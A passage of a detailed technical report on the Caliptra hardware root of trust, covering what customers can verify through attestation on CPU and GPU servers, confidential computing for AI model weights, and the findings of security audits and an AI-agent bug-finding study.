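| Contents of Caliptra's ROM | Chipmaker, from the public code | No, short of taking chips apart |
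| Obfuscation key | Chipmaker, or a PUF in the chip | No |
| Key for certificate requests | Chipmaker | No |
| Noise source | Chipmaker or its supplier | No |
| Memories, clock and reset | Chipmaker | No |
| Debug and scan signals | Chipmaker | Partly: the certificate shows the debug state that Caliptra received |
| Bus identities | Chipmaker | No |
| UDS seed | Caliptra's ROM or factory equipment | No |
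| Key hashes, life-cycle state and rollback setting | Chipmaker, and the owner for the owner's key | Yes, as Caliptra received them |
| IDevID certificate | Chipmaker's certificate authority | Partly: the signature, but not whether the key is in a real chip |
| Caliptra's firmware | Chipmaker signs, owner can co-sign | Yes, from the hash in the certificates |
| MCU's ROM | Chipmaker | No |
| MCU's firmware | Chipmaker | Partly: the hash, and the source if the chipmaker publishes it |
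| Debug-unlock keys and repair tokens | Chipmaker | No |
| Field entropy | Owner, through the chipmaker's function | Partly: the owner can see that LDevID changed |

The case for Caliptra is that a fixed block reduces how much people have to trust. With a private root of trust, outsiders would also have to trust the key derivation, cryptographic engines, key vault and boot code without being able to inspect them, and they might not know enough to draw up this table. Caliptra's designers have published those parts and documented what the chipmaker must get right in the rest.

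The table supports this argument in the case of careless chipmakers. Most of the inputs have published rules, so an engineer has a checklist and an auditor with access to the chip's private design can look for specific errors. Anyone can also look for mistakes in the published RTL or ROM.

The evidence that chipmakers must provide is weaker. The core's integration specification has a table with 71 entries, and for 47 of them the only evidence required is a statement of conformance written by the chipmaker. Five require a test on the finished silicon, and three require a report or simulation from the design tools. The other 16 deal with bus identities and list no evidence. CHIPS Alliance doesn't require chipmakers to publish the statements, so a tenant probably won't see them, though a large buyer may be able to demand them.

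The argument is much weaker against a dishonest chipmaker. An outsider can fully check only two of the 16 inputs, and even those checks assume that the chip has a genuine Caliptra ROM and a secret UDS. Narrowing the list doesn't help much, because a chipmaker can cheat with the certificate authority alone. It could build every chip exactly as published and still use the authority to create a false identity for a computer that contains no Caliptra.

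Browser makers faced a similar problem with the authorities that issue website certificates, and several now require those authorities to record certificates in public logs. The Caliptra specification has no such requirement for chips. If it did, a chipmaker would have to record any false identities publicly, although the log wouldn't prove that every identity belonged to a real processor.

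## What a customer can verify on a server with a CPU and a GPU

Suppose a company wants to run its AI model on a rented server with one CPU and one GPU, and wants proof of the server's state before sending the weights. This example assumes that both chips contain Caliptra 2.x in subsystem mode. No known public source confirms that such a server exists.

The customer needs to know which firmware and settings the CPU and GPU started with, and Caliptra can report that. The customer also needs evidence that the model will run in a protected virtual machine that the cloud operator can't read, but Caliptra doesn't produce that evidence.

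### Sending the challenge

The customer creates a fresh random number for each chip and sends both to the server. Software there passes them on using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard way to ask a device for its certificates and measurements. The exchange with each chip goes roughly as follows:

1. The requester and the chip agree on a protocol version and on algorithms.
2. The requester asks for a hash of the chip's certificate chain, and downloads the chain if it doesn't already have it.
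3. The requester sends a random number as a challenge. The chip signs its reply, which proves that it has the private key for its certificate.
4. The requester asks for the measurements, which the chip can also sign together with a random number.

The requester may be the server's BMC or a program in the customer's virtual machine. A malicious requester can block the exchange, but it can't alter a signed reply or reuse an old one without the customer noticing.

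The sequence already works in simulation, though with a generic device rather than Caliptra. *SPDM attestation E2E findings from Renode testing* (Beihl, 2026) describes running it on an emulated BMC in 14 scenarios, including one in which the device had the wrong key.

In subsystem mode, the program that answers SPDM requests runs on the MCU, outside the Caliptra core. It writes the reply and has Caliptra sign it.

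### A signing key that depends on the measurements

The MCU makes this request through the DICE Protection Environment (DPE), a Trusted Computing Group interface that lets other parts of a chip use keys without holding them. One DPE command records a component's measurement, another creates a certificate for a key based on the measurements so far, and a third signs data with that key.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1* describes how Caliptra computes the attestation key anew for every request:

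1. The runtime firmware collects the component's measurements and those of the components before it, back to the record of Caliptra's own firmware in PCR3.
2. It combines them with the runtime alias secret, using HMAC, to get a new secret.
3. It derives a P-384 key pair from this secret.
4. It signs the data, or returns the public key for a certificate, and then erases the secret and the private key.

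If the operator requests a certificate and then loads different firmware into one of the chip's controllers, the MCU reports the new measurement to Caliptra. Caliptra then derives a different key to sign the customer's random number, so the signature doesn't match the old certificate. The operator has to request a new certificate, which lists the new firmware. A valid signature on the random number therefore also shows that the measurements in the certificate are the latest ones reported to Caliptra. If the chipmaker's firmware makes a change without reporting it, the key stays the same.

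For each component, the certificate contains the hash of the latest firmware, a cumulative hash of everything that component has loaded, a four-byte name and the bus tag of the sender that reported it. Caliptra also measures the list of tags that may use its mailbox. A customer can see whether that list changes, but only the chipmaker can say which part of the chip has which tag.

DPE signs whatever data the MCU gives it. If an attacker controlled the MCU, the SPDM reply could contain false measurements and still have a valid signature. The customer should therefore compare the reply with the certificate, because Caliptra's own firmware fills in the measurements there. The certificate includes the hash of the MCU's firmware, which Caliptra computed itself during boot. For components that the MCU measured, the certificate is only as reliable as the MCU.

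In this firmware release, DPE supports only P-384, even though the certificates above it can also carry ML-DSA signatures. Caliptra has a separate command that signs all 32 measurement registers and a random number with ML-DSA, but a customer who relies on DPE has no protection against a quantum computer at the last step. This will matter for servers still in use when such a computer exists, but it isn't urgent, because a future quantum computer can't change the result of a check made years earlier.

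If the runtime firmware finds that its records may be corrupt, it replaces its secret with zeros and derives a new key from them. The chip can still answer challenges, but its certificates no longer chain to the chipmaker's root key. To the customer, this looks the same as a forgery until the operator power-cycles the chip.

### Checking one chip's reply

The customer starts at the chipmaker's root key and works down, because each certificate is credible only if the firmware that issued it is sound. CHIPS Alliance describes the checks in this order:

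1. Do the certificates for the chip's permanent identity and LDevID lead to a root key that the customer already trusts?
2. Does the FMC alias certificate show an acceptable FMC, with debugging locked?
3. Does the runtime alias certificate show an acceptable version of the runtime firmware?
4. Does the log of earlier versions match PCR3, and does it contain any version with a known vulnerability?
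5. Are the measurements of the rest of the chip acceptable?
6. Does the signed reply contain the customer's random number?

The fifth check depends on the result of the fourth. If a vulnerable version of Caliptra's firmware ran earlier, an attacker could have used it to change the other components' measurements, which Caliptra keeps in ordinary memory. But the attacker couldn't have removed the record of that version from PCR3. A customer who finds a vulnerable version in the log should also reject the other components' measurements, even if they look correct and Caliptra now runs repaired firmware.

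The log may be hard to get. Caliptra's internal log is lost during a firmware update, so the operator has to save a copy before each one. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra SPDM VDM Commands* defines a command for retrieving an attestation log over SPDM, but chipmakers don't have to support it. Without a complete log, the customer can see that PCR3 doesn't match the value expected from a simple boot but can't tell which firmware versions ran.

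The customer then repeats all the checks for the other chip. Each one leaves something that only the chipmaker can vouch for:

| Evidence | What the customer learns | What the customer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | The chipmaker certified this identity | The chipmaker certifies only genuine chips, and nobody has copied this chip's secret |
| Debug and life-cycle flags | Caliptra received the signals for a locked production chip | The signals match the state of the rest of the chip |
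| Hashes of Caliptra's firmware | Which version is running | The ROM is genuine, and the published code has no serious flaw |
| Hash of the MCU's firmware | Which release is running | Private code does what the chipmaker claims |
| Other measurements | What the chipmaker's firmware reported | The report is true and complete |
| Signed random number | A device with the right key answered just now | The device is in the server that will receive the weights |

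The last row matters because a signature doesn't show where a chip is. A dishonest operator could forward the challenge to an uncompromised server elsewhere and then ask the customer to send the weights to a compromised one. The customer can prevent this by encrypting the weights with a key that exists only inside the attested machine. Caliptra's boot report doesn't supply such a key for the customer's virtual machine.

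### Where the reference values come from

To evaluate a hash, the customer needs a list of acceptable hashes. Chipmakers publish these reference values in signed files. The verifier looks up the file for the chip's firmware version, checks the signature and compares the hashes.

The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token* defines a common format for the evidence, which a chip can send over SPDM. Every token must contain the random number, the debug status, the measurements and an identifier for the format. The measurements have the same structure as the reference values, so a program can compare them field by field. For firmware, the fields include the name, version, security version number and current hash. For settings, they can include the fuses and whether memory encryption is on.

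A token can also contain optional links to the reference values and to outside security reviews. The link to a review is useful because the customer can learn from the reference file only that the chipmaker approves of the firmware.

For Caliptra's own firmware, the customer can also compare the hash with that of a build from the published source. If the MCU firmware is private, the chipmaker's signature is often the only reason to accept its hash.

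With NVIDIA's existing system, a customer can confirm that a hash matches the published value without knowing what the hash measures. In the forum post *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer who had worked out the steps of GPU attestation still had to ask what NVIDIA's published driver values represented.

### Caliptra's report and the protected virtual machine

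Even if both chips pass every check above, the operator could still read the weights, because Caliptra's report doesn't show whether the customer's program is running in a protected virtual machine.

The customer therefore needs a second report from the CPU. On AMD's processors, SEV-SNP produces a report on one virtual machine. It contains a hash of the machine's initial contents and the versions of AMD's security firmware. It also has space for data from the virtual machine, such as the hash of a public key. The customer can check the report and then encrypt the weights with that key, so only the program in the attested virtual machine can decrypt them.

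The GPU needs its own protection, because data on the link between the CPU and GPU would otherwise be exposed. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports that on NVIDIA's H100, the driver in the virtual machine and the GPU use SPDM to agree on a secret, then derive encryption keys from it. The virtual machine encrypts the weights and puts them in a shared buffer, and the GPU copies them into protected memory and decrypts them. Someone who reads the buffer or taps the link sees only encrypted data.

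The weights are unencrypted once they reach the H100's memory. Access controls keep the host out, but they wouldn't stop someone who opened the package and probed the connections inside. NVIDIA excludes that attack from its threat model as impractical. Attestation can't address the concern of a customer who disagrees, because the GPU is working as designed.

Newer hardware can encrypt the link directly, without the shared buffer. This requires support from the CPU, the GPU and any switch between them (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). Caliptra provides only part of this support. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* includes the general protocol code but leaves the drivers for the link hardware to the chipmaker.

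The weights should therefore reach the GPU only after these steps:

1. The customer checks Caliptra's report on each chip.
2. The customer checks the CPU's report on the virtual machine, which contains a program for verifying the GPU.
3. That program checks the GPU's report and sets up the encrypted connection.
4. The customer sends the weights, encrypted with the virtual machine's key.

The customer doesn't have to trust the operator to check the GPU, because the report in step 2 covers the program that does it.

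### Who signs these reports today

On AMD's server CPUs, a small built-in security processor called the AMD Secure Processor signs the SEV-SNP reports. It normally uses the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, which depends on the chip's secrets and the versions of its security firmware. The key's certificate chain leads to AMD's root key. AMD introduced SEV-SNP before the Caliptra project began, so the original design didn't need Caliptra. It isn't clear whether AMD plans to connect SEV-SNP to Caliptra in later chips.

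NVIDIA's sources are inconsistent about which processor produces the GPU's report. Gu and colleagues found that the company's patents name SEC2, a security processor with sole access to the identity key in the fuses, while a 2023 NVIDIA presentation points to the FSP. A third candidate is the GSP, which manages the GPU, because the GPU's identity certificate corresponds to the GSP's boot ROM.

The keys are better documented. NVIDIA puts a unique identity key into each GPU at the factory. During boot, the GPU derives an attestation key from measurements of its early firmware and security fuses, and the identity key signs the attestation key's certificate. This resembles Caliptra's method, but the GPU's certificate chain leads through NVIDIA's own hardware to NVIDIA's root key. The Linux kernel documentation on the FSP doesn't mention Caliptra, and no public document found so far links NVIDIA's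 GPU reports to Caliptra.

In the example, the customer would receive a boot report and a separate confidential-computing report from each chip. Without a link between them, the customer could not tell whether the CPU's two reports came from the same CPU. A dishonest operator could combine a Caliptra report from a sound processor with an SEV-SNP report from one whose debug port was open.

Chipmakers could close this gap with DPE, which can certify keys for other parts of the chip. If Caliptra certified the key that signs the virtual machine reports, one certificate chain would cover both the boot and the workload. The customer would still have to trust the Secure Processor's private firmware to describe the virtual machine accurately.

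### Are mixed fleets easier to verify?

When Microsoft announced Caliptra in 2022, Russinovich and Kelly promised "trustworthy and easily verifiable attestation" and consistent scaling of confidential workloads across distributed systems. The example supports part of this. If both chips contain the same version of Caliptra, the customer can use one program to read both sets of certificates and check both signatures. But that program needs different data for each chipmaker:

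| Part of the check | With Caliptra in both chips |
|---|---|
| Identity levels and certificate fields | The same |
| Signature and hash algorithms | The same for the same Caliptra version |
| Calculation of PCR3 from the log | The same |
| Caliptra's firmware hashes | Should match if both companies build the same release unchanged |
| Root keys and revocation services | Different for each chipmaker |
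| MCU firmware and its reference values | Different for each chipmaker |
| Names and meanings of other components and settings | Different for each chipmaker, often for each product |
| Report on the protected virtual machine | Different for AMD and Intel |
| GPU's confidential-computing status | Specific to the GPU maker |

A cloud provider with five kinds of chip could therefore maintain one verifier for boot reports instead of five, but would still need five sets of reference values and someone who understood each set. This saves the provider work, but it helps a tenant less, because the tenant has to decide whether a setting on an unfamiliar chip is dangerous.

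Some of the uniformity doesn't depend on Caliptra. According to NVIDIA (2025), its networking devices already answer SPDM requests and use SHA-384 and P-384. Any chipmaker can adopt the Open Compute Project's token format with its own root of trust. A cloud provider could ask for these standards in its contracts without asking chipmakers to change their circuits.

But implementations of the same standard can differ in ways that shared code would prevent. Trusted Firmware-M's *DICE Protection Environment* describes another open-source implementation of DPE, which issues certificates as CBOR Web Tokens, a compact binary format, while Caliptra uses the X.509 format common on the web. A verifier written for one can't read the other's certificates, even though both follow DPE. SPDM also has several versions. NVIDIA's networking devices use 1.1, while OpenPRoT's *SPDM* sets 1.2 as the baseline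 for its motherboard firmware. Even the Open Compute Project's token allows up to five private fields.

NVIDIA's software also needs checks specific to its products. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists separate results for the signatures on the reference files for the driver and the GPU boot firmware, and for whether the GPU belongs to a supported generation. Caliptra could replace some of the identity checks, but a verifier would still need information about NVIDIA's driver.

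For now, customers can leave the checking to a verification service. Intel offers one that accepts evidence from an Intel virtual machine and an NVIDIA GPU together. It checks the Intel part itself, forwards the GPU part to NVIDIA's service and combines the results. This is convenient, but it means each company checks its own hardware. CENSUS, a security firm that tested Intel's and NVIDIA's services, found that the main attestation steps worked as expected, but that outsiders couldn't verify some firmware and the signing system concentrated trust in the vendors.

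A common format would make it easier for customers or independent companies to run the whole check themselves. The IETF (2026), which develops internet standards, has a draft format for reporting on devices attached to a protected virtual machine, starting with those that support SPDM. An independent verifier could use it to apply the same policy to GPUs from different makers, but would still need the companies that wrote any private firmware to supply its reference values.

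## What outside reviews have found and what they cover

Nearly all the published results are about the Caliptra design, which all chipmakers share, rather than finished chips that contain it. A review of the design can find mistakes in the firmware or the RTL, but checking how a particular company wired the block, filled its ROM or protected its keys requires a review of the finished chip and access to the chipmaker's private files.

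### The 2023 audit

NCC Group, a security consultancy, audited Caliptra's firmware for Microsoft in August and September 2023, before the project finished version 1.0. The audit was part of SAFE, an Open Compute Project programme in which approved firms review data-center devices using a common method. The full report, *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023), is public.

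Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the ROM, the FMC and the runtime firmware. The RTL was out of scope, though they read parts of it to understand the mailbox and briefly checked the elliptic-curve engine for common mistakes, without finding any. They reported 26 findings, none of them critical:

| Part of the firmware | High | Medium | Low | Informational | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
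| DPE | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| ROM | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Drivers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| FMC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| General | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Library for the rest of the chip | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 5 | 6 | 13 | 26 |

The high-severity finding in the ROM was probably the more dangerous of the two. The ROM checked firmware with one of Caliptra's hash engines, which the rest of the chip could also use. A malicious chip could interfere so that the ROM approved a genuine image but ran a different one. If a chipmaker had put that ROM into silicon, no update could have removed the flaw.

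The other high-severity finding was in DPE, the interface that lets other parts of the chip use Caliptra's keys. A request on behalf of one component could change the key Caliptra used for another. The certificate in an attestation could then contain a public key that didn't match the signature. The medium-severity findings in DPE included a timing difference that could reveal the secret handles for its records, and ways to corrupt those records or use up all the handles.

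NCC Group checked the repairs in October, and the report's table lists 25 of the 26 findings as fixed. It lists the other, an informational finding about handles that DPE doesn't replace after an error, as "Risk Accepted", although the summary says the Caliptra team had correctly fixed every finding by October 13. Half the findings were informational, and the full report explains that those don't describe current vulnerabilities, so the count of 26 vulnerabilities in NCC Group's announcement, *Public Report Caliptra Security Assessment*, is too high.

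The auditors praised the choice of Rust and found only one memory-corruption bug, of low severity. Their check of memory safety was incomplete because Caliptra had hundreds of blocks of code marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't guarantee that memory access is correct. They concentrated on the blocks an attacker could reach through the mailbox or firmware loading. They also had to judge DPE, the part with the most findings, against an old version of its specification, because the current draft was available only to members of the Trusted Computing Group.

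### What became of the recommendations

NCC Group recommended blocking the rest of the chip from accessing Caliptra's hash engine. Version 1.x kept that access, but version 2.0 removed it.

Kisliakov and colleagues also recommended that Caliptra load its own firmware. They argued that when other code on the chip delivers the firmware, that code is the real starting point for the chip's measurements, because Caliptra can't verify that code. Subsystem mode mostly fixes this. Caliptra's ROM now receives its firmware over I3C, but the MCU's ROM still runs first.

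The auditors were less impressed by the defences against electrical glitches, which can make a processor skip an instruction. Caliptra's ROM inserts random delays and counts function calls to detect skipped ones. Developers had to mark each function they wanted to protect, and they missed some critical ones. The check was also vulnerable to glitches until the project strengthened it. The auditors compared adding such protection by hand to "playing whack-a-mole" and recommended hardware sensors that detect abnormal voltage or timing. Chipmakers are still largely responsible for physical countermeasures.

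### Searching for bugs with AI agents

*MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to search for security bugs in Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT. General-purpose bug finders often look for crashes, but many flaws in a root of trust don't cause any. For example, letting the wrong part of the chip issue a command may be a serious bug even if the command works perfectly. The agents therefore need information about what the firmware is supposed to trust.

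Their system, Mjolnir, works as follows:

1. An agent surveys the project and summarises its boot stages, its trust boundaries and any deliberate defences that could look like mistakes. Nearly all the agents also receive a threat model of at most 90 lines.
2. Separate agents each examine one source file and propose findings.
3. Another agent merges findings that have the same cause.
4. A sceptical reviewer agent rejects those that the source code and the threat model don't support.
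5. For each remaining finding, an agent tries to write a test that triggers the bug in the project's own test tools.
6. A program checks that the agent changed only test code, and the reviewer agent then examines the test and its output.

The Caliptra tests ran on a software model of the hardware or with stand-ins for it, and never on a real chip. Maintainers then judged the findings that were still open:

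| Target | Scans | Confirmed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra's runtime firmware | 9, with three models | 37 |
| Caliptra's MCU ROM and message protocols | 1 | 9 |
| Caliptra's DPE code | 1 | 0 |
| OpenTitan's boot firmware | 1 | 3 |
| OpenTitan's RTL | 1 | 5 |
| OpenPRoT's services | 1 | 10 |

The maintainers hadn't known about any of these bugs. Of the 64 confirmed findings, 46 are in Caliptra, with 37 in its runtime firmware and nine in other parts.

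Precision is the share of findings that turned out to be real. In the runtime firmware, it was 100% for Gemini 3.8 Flash (24 of 24) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (3 of 3). For Gemini 4 Argon, maintainers confirmed 10 of a sample of 12, or 83.3%. A single agent using Gemini 3.8 Flash without the rest of the system reached 66.7% to 78.6%, depending on its setup. Much of the improvement came from the information about the project, since precision fell to 76.2% without the threat model.

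### How to read the number 37

The 37 findings include duplicates, because the study didn't remove repeats between scans. The 24 from Gemini 3.8 Flash come from three scans of the same code, and a rough comparison of their locations suggests about 16 distinct problems. However, Gemini 4 Argon's three scans left about 68 findings open, and maintainers looked at only 12 of them, so the rest may include many more real bugs.

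The definition of a bug is also broad. It includes any code that fails to enforce one of the project's security goals or lacks a defence that the threat model requires, even if nobody has demonstrated an attack on deployed hardware. For example, a missing second check against glitches is a bug even if an attacker would need physical access and a lot of luck to exploit it.

The maintainers disagreed about which findings were real bugs. More than one of them labelled 56 of the findings from the runtime firmware (including some by the simpler agents), and they agreed only 51% of the time. One reviewer rejected 32 of the 56 and another rejected 15, mainly because the first gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the bug on its own. MacDonald and colleagues settled the 26 disputes themselves and judged 20 of them to be real bugs. Leaving out all the disputed findings doesn't change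 the precision for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which would be 18 out of 18. It's hard to say how many of the 37 would worry a cloud provider, and outsiders can't judge yet because MacDonald and colleagues are withholding the details until the projects have fixed the bugs.

Mjolnir's developers have close ties to the projects. Four of the five did the work while at Google, which co-founded Caliptra, and Lundin lists Caliptra itself as an affiliation. Their work is therefore not an independent audit in the way NCC Group's was, although Microsoft paid for that audit. The developers had a reason to make their tool look good, but people close to Caliptra have little reason to exaggerate the number of its bugs. The ties probably also helped, because the tool depends on an accurate threat model.

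### How many bugs a scan misses

To find out how much Mjolnir overlooks, the researchers also tested it on known bugs. They reviewed 295 changes made to Caliptra's core firmware after the March 2026 release and found 34 that fixed security bugs present in that release. All 34 fixes came after the training cutoffs of the two models in the test, so they shouldn't have been in the models' training data.

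In one scan with each model, Mjolnir found 10 of the 34 bugs using Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 using Gemini 4 Argon. The best single agent found 7 and 12, respectively. Mjolnir missed some bugs because the sceptical reviewer rejected them. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the agents that read the source files found 18 of the 34, but the reviewer rejected eight of those.

A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that code is safe. This applies to DPE, where NCC Group had 11 findings in 2023 and Mjolnir confirmed none in 2026. The code may well have improved, but the reviewer rejected all seven candidates from a single scan, and some could have been real. Repeating a scan helps, since of the 25 distinct problems found in five scans of the runtime firmware with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 16 turned up in only one scan.

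Rust doesn't prevent missing permission checks, faulty authentication or signature checks, or data changing between the moment Caliptra checks it and the moment it uses it. Fifteen of the 34 known bugs involve such errors. NCC Group's high-severity finding in the ROM involved data that could change after Caliptra checked it but before it used it. At least three of the 34 bugs are of the same kind, in code from a release more than two years later.

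Five of the 34 have a CVE number, which identifies a publicly disclosed vulnerability:

| Vulnerability | Severity | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5818 | High | Updates to the MCU's firmware could avoid authentication |
| CVE-2026-6458 | Medium | An encryption mode's integrity check left out part of the data in some cases |
| CVE-2026-7328 | Medium | Some subsystem commands didn't check the caller's privileges or the address supplied |
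| CVE-2026-11835 | Medium | Firmware in outside memory could change after Caliptra had checked it |
| CVE-2026-11836 | Low | Permission to unlock debugging wasn't tied to one device |

An early prototype of Mjolnir found CVE-2026-7328. CVE-2026-11835 resembles the possible weakness in the subsystem's staging memory, where the published update steps don't include a second hash.

All five bugs are in functions that version 2.x added, such as control over the MCU, encryption for the rest of the chip and debug unlocking, so chips with version 1.x are probably unaffected. This supports Kelly's warning in 2022 that security blocks get weaker as people add features. The new functions were also the least tested, so their share of the bugs may fall over time.

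### Which bugs an update can fix

Whether a chip already in a server can get rid of a bug depends on where the faulty code is. The study lists the files that contained each of the 34 known bugs, which allows a rough count:

| Location of the bug | Number | Can an update fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime firmware only | 14 | Yes |
| FMC | 1 | Yes, at the next cold boot |
| Code that several stages can share | 9 | Yes in the firmware, but not in the ROM if the ROM contains the same code |
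| ROM | 10 | No, apart from any part of the bug that is also in the firmware |

At least ten of the 34 bugs are therefore permanent in any chip built with that version of the ROM, including faults in the code that checks new firmware. A workaround in the FMC can't repair a check that the ROM performs before the FMC starts.

There may be few or no such chips. The affected ROM dates from March 2026 at the latest, and processor designs take a long time to reach volume production. A chipmaker that hadn't yet committed its ROM to silicon could have switched to the corrected version. An attestation doesn't identify the ROM, so customers would have to ask the chipmaker which release it used.

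Bugs in the firmware can also stay in servers for a long time. After the project publishes a fix, each chipmaker has to build, test and sign the new firmware, and each cloud provider has to install it. In the meantime, attackers can read the public fix and work out the bug. Customers may not hear about the bug, because 29 of the 34 fixes came without a security advisory. Some of those 29 didn't need an advisory because they concerned unfinished features or extra layers of defence.

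A fix also doesn't stop someone from reinstalling the old version unless it raises the firmware's security version number. CHIPS Alliance's project page lists this number as 0 for every firmware release from 1.0 to 2.0. Customers can still reject the old firmware by its hash if they know to do so.

### Less is public about the hardware

Mistakes in the RTL are as permanent as those in the ROM, but outsiders have published much less about the RTL. NCC Group left it out of its audit, and the only RTL that Mjolnir searched was OpenTitan's. The main exceptions are the power-analysis studies of Adams Bridge, which cover only one accelerator.

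In its 2025 slide deck, CHIPS Alliance says that the RTL, ROM and firmware have all had a SAFE audit. The RTL audit must be a different review from NCC Group's in 2023, but no full report on the RTL has turned up. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) mentions the security firm's "ongoing work" assessing Caliptra, so there may be results that only the project has seen.

Caspia Technologies (2026), which sells software for finding security flaws in chip designs, announced in May that its tool had found 10 critical and more than 50 high-priority problems in Caliptra's RTL. The company described only one type of problem, in which the bit patterns representing two of a circuit's states are too similar, so an electrical glitch can more easily push the circuit into a protected state.

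The numbers should be treated with caution, though the concern is reasonable. The company was advertising the tool and didn't say in its announcement that any Caliptra maintainer had confirmed the findings. In the Mjolnir study, about a quarter of the sampled findings from agents that looked at one file at a time were wrong, often because a check elsewhere in the code already handled the problem. An automated search of more than 300,000 lines of RTL could easily make similar mistakes.

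### What a SAFE review promises

SAFE stands for Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement. *Open Compute Project*, a page by Tetrel, one of the approved reviewers, describes three levels. Scope 1 covers attacks from outside the chip, such as through its firmware storage or debug ports. Scope 2 adds attacks by one part of the device on another, which matters for Caliptra because it handles requests from the rest of the chip. Scope 3 covers physical attacks, such as glitches and power analysis.

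The reviewer writes a long report for the vendor, which doesn't have to publish it. After the vendor makes fixes, the reviewer can check them and issue a short, signed, machine-readable report. The vendor also decides whether and when to publish the short report. A customer who finds no report can't tell whether no review took place or the vendor withheld the results.

A SAFE review has no pass mark. NCC Group's guide to the process describes a completed review as assurance only that it was done using a standard approach. In January 2026, the Open Compute Project added a separate set of minimum requirements called S.O.L.I.D., according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*. Vendors self-declare that they meet these requirements, and reviewers such as Tetrel look at the declarations during a SAFE assessment.

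### The audit of a finished product

The trademark audit is the closest thing Caliptra has to a check of the finished chip. A manufacturer must complete it before claiming that a product uses Caliptra, and Keysight says many companies combine it with a SAFE review. Tetrel also carries out these audits.

The rules are public. The project's introduction, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, links to a trademark policy, a description of the audit process and a document called *Caliptra Checklist and Evaluation Methodology*. Thales' *Strengthening the Fundamental Security Pillars for Caliptra*, a brochure for the company's key-storage hardware, quotes two of the checklist's requirements:

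- The UDS seed and the field entropy must come from a cryptographically secure random number generator, and its noise source must comply with the US standard SP 800-90B.
- The IDevID certificate and those of the authorities above it must use the specified formats and approved algorithms.

The first of these could make up for the ROM's lenient checks on its noise source, because an auditor who asks for proof that the source meets SP 800-90B could catch a poor one before the chipmaker gives thousands of chips predictable secrets.

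Audits can also cover many of the inputs that customers can't check, such as the wiring of the debug signals and the protection of the factory's keys. For most of the integration rules, though, the only evidence is the chipmaker's own statement of conformance, so an auditor who just confirms that the statement exists adds very little. To provide an independent check, the auditor has to compare the statement with the private design.

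The subsystem's memories and bus are exempt from the rule that the published blocks must stay unchanged, so the auditor has to examine them separately for each chip, even if several companies use identical Caliptra RTL.

The founders also have a conflict of interest, because their committee controls the trademark and three of them have committed to using Caliptra in their own chips. Using outside auditors reduces this problem, but customers could trust the result more easily if they could read it.

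We found no published audit result for any product and no list of products that have passed. Axiado advertises Caliptra 1.0 in chips that are on sale, so under the rules it should have completed an audit, but its announcement is not evidence that it did. Companies that don't use the Caliptra name don't need an audit.

OpenTitan is ahead of Caliptra in laboratory testing. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* reports on tests of production chips, including attempts to extract information through side channels such as power consumption. OpenTitan's Earl Grey is a standalone chip, so one evaluation is useful to everyone who buys it. Caliptra's resistance to the same attacks depends on the layout, noise source and power supply of the surrounding processor, so a laboratory would have to repeat the tests for each processor model.

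### FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. One official programme (CAVP) tests the algorithms and another (CMVP) certifies the complete module. The project's slides describe Caliptra as "FIPS 140-3 Ready", "CAVP ready" and "CMVP capable". These labels mean that the design should be able to get a certificate, but they are not certificates themselves. A chipmaker that needs certification has to apply with its own product.

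Caliptra's FIPS readiness was also incomplete. One of the 34 known bugs made the firmware report certain signature checks as FIPS-approved when it shouldn't have. Another was a missing test, required by the standard, to check that the two halves of a storage encryption key are different. The project has fixed both.

### Early warning or shared weakness

The bug counts can be read as evidence that openness works, because outsiders found the flaws and the project repaired them. But they also support a case against sharing the block, since four competitors can end up with the same flaw in their products.

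In a 2023 audit, NCC Group found a flaw that could have let a chip run unsigned code, and the project fixed it before finishing version 1.0. Microsoft paid for the audit, but every chipmaker using Caliptra benefited. Mjolnir now also helps find new bugs before release. It runs on proposed changes in three root-of-trust code repositories and checked more than 800 of them in four months.

Comparing Caliptra's bug count with that of a private root of trust would be unfair because nobody outside the company can search the private design's source code in a similar way. A low number of published bugs is therefore weak evidence that a private design has few bugs. A flaw in a private design can also persist through several products, as one in AMD's debug interface did through three generations of server processors.

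Openness also helps attackers. A scan of Caliptra's runtime firmware cost between about $8 and $180, depending on the model, and Mjolnir's code is public. An attacker can run it on each new release and needs only one useful bug that the maintainers have missed or that chipmakers have been slow to fix. MacDonald and colleagues reply that attackers can already use general-purpose models and other public tools for this. That is true and is a reason to scan more, but it doesn't remove the advantage to attackers.

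The case against a shared block is strongest for permanent flaws. CHIPS Alliance expects millions of Caliptra instances, and chipmakers are meant to use the reference code unmodified. A serious bug in a ROM release could therefore affect CPUs, GPUs and drives from several companies at once. A cloud provider might then have no unaffected machines to move its customers to, whereas it would probably have some if the companies used separate designs.

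For an individual customer, though, a shared design can be safer than separate ones. The company in the earlier example needs both the CPU and the GPU to be sound before it sends its model. Suppose, for illustration, that any root-of-trust design has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. If the two chips share a design, the customer's risk is 10%. If each has its own, the chance that at least one is flawed is 19%. But sharing a design also makes it more likely that a failure will affect everyone at the same time.

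The shared block is also less of a risk because chips will contain different versions of it and different ROM releases. For example, all five vulnerabilities published in 2026 seem to be in features that version 1.x lacks.

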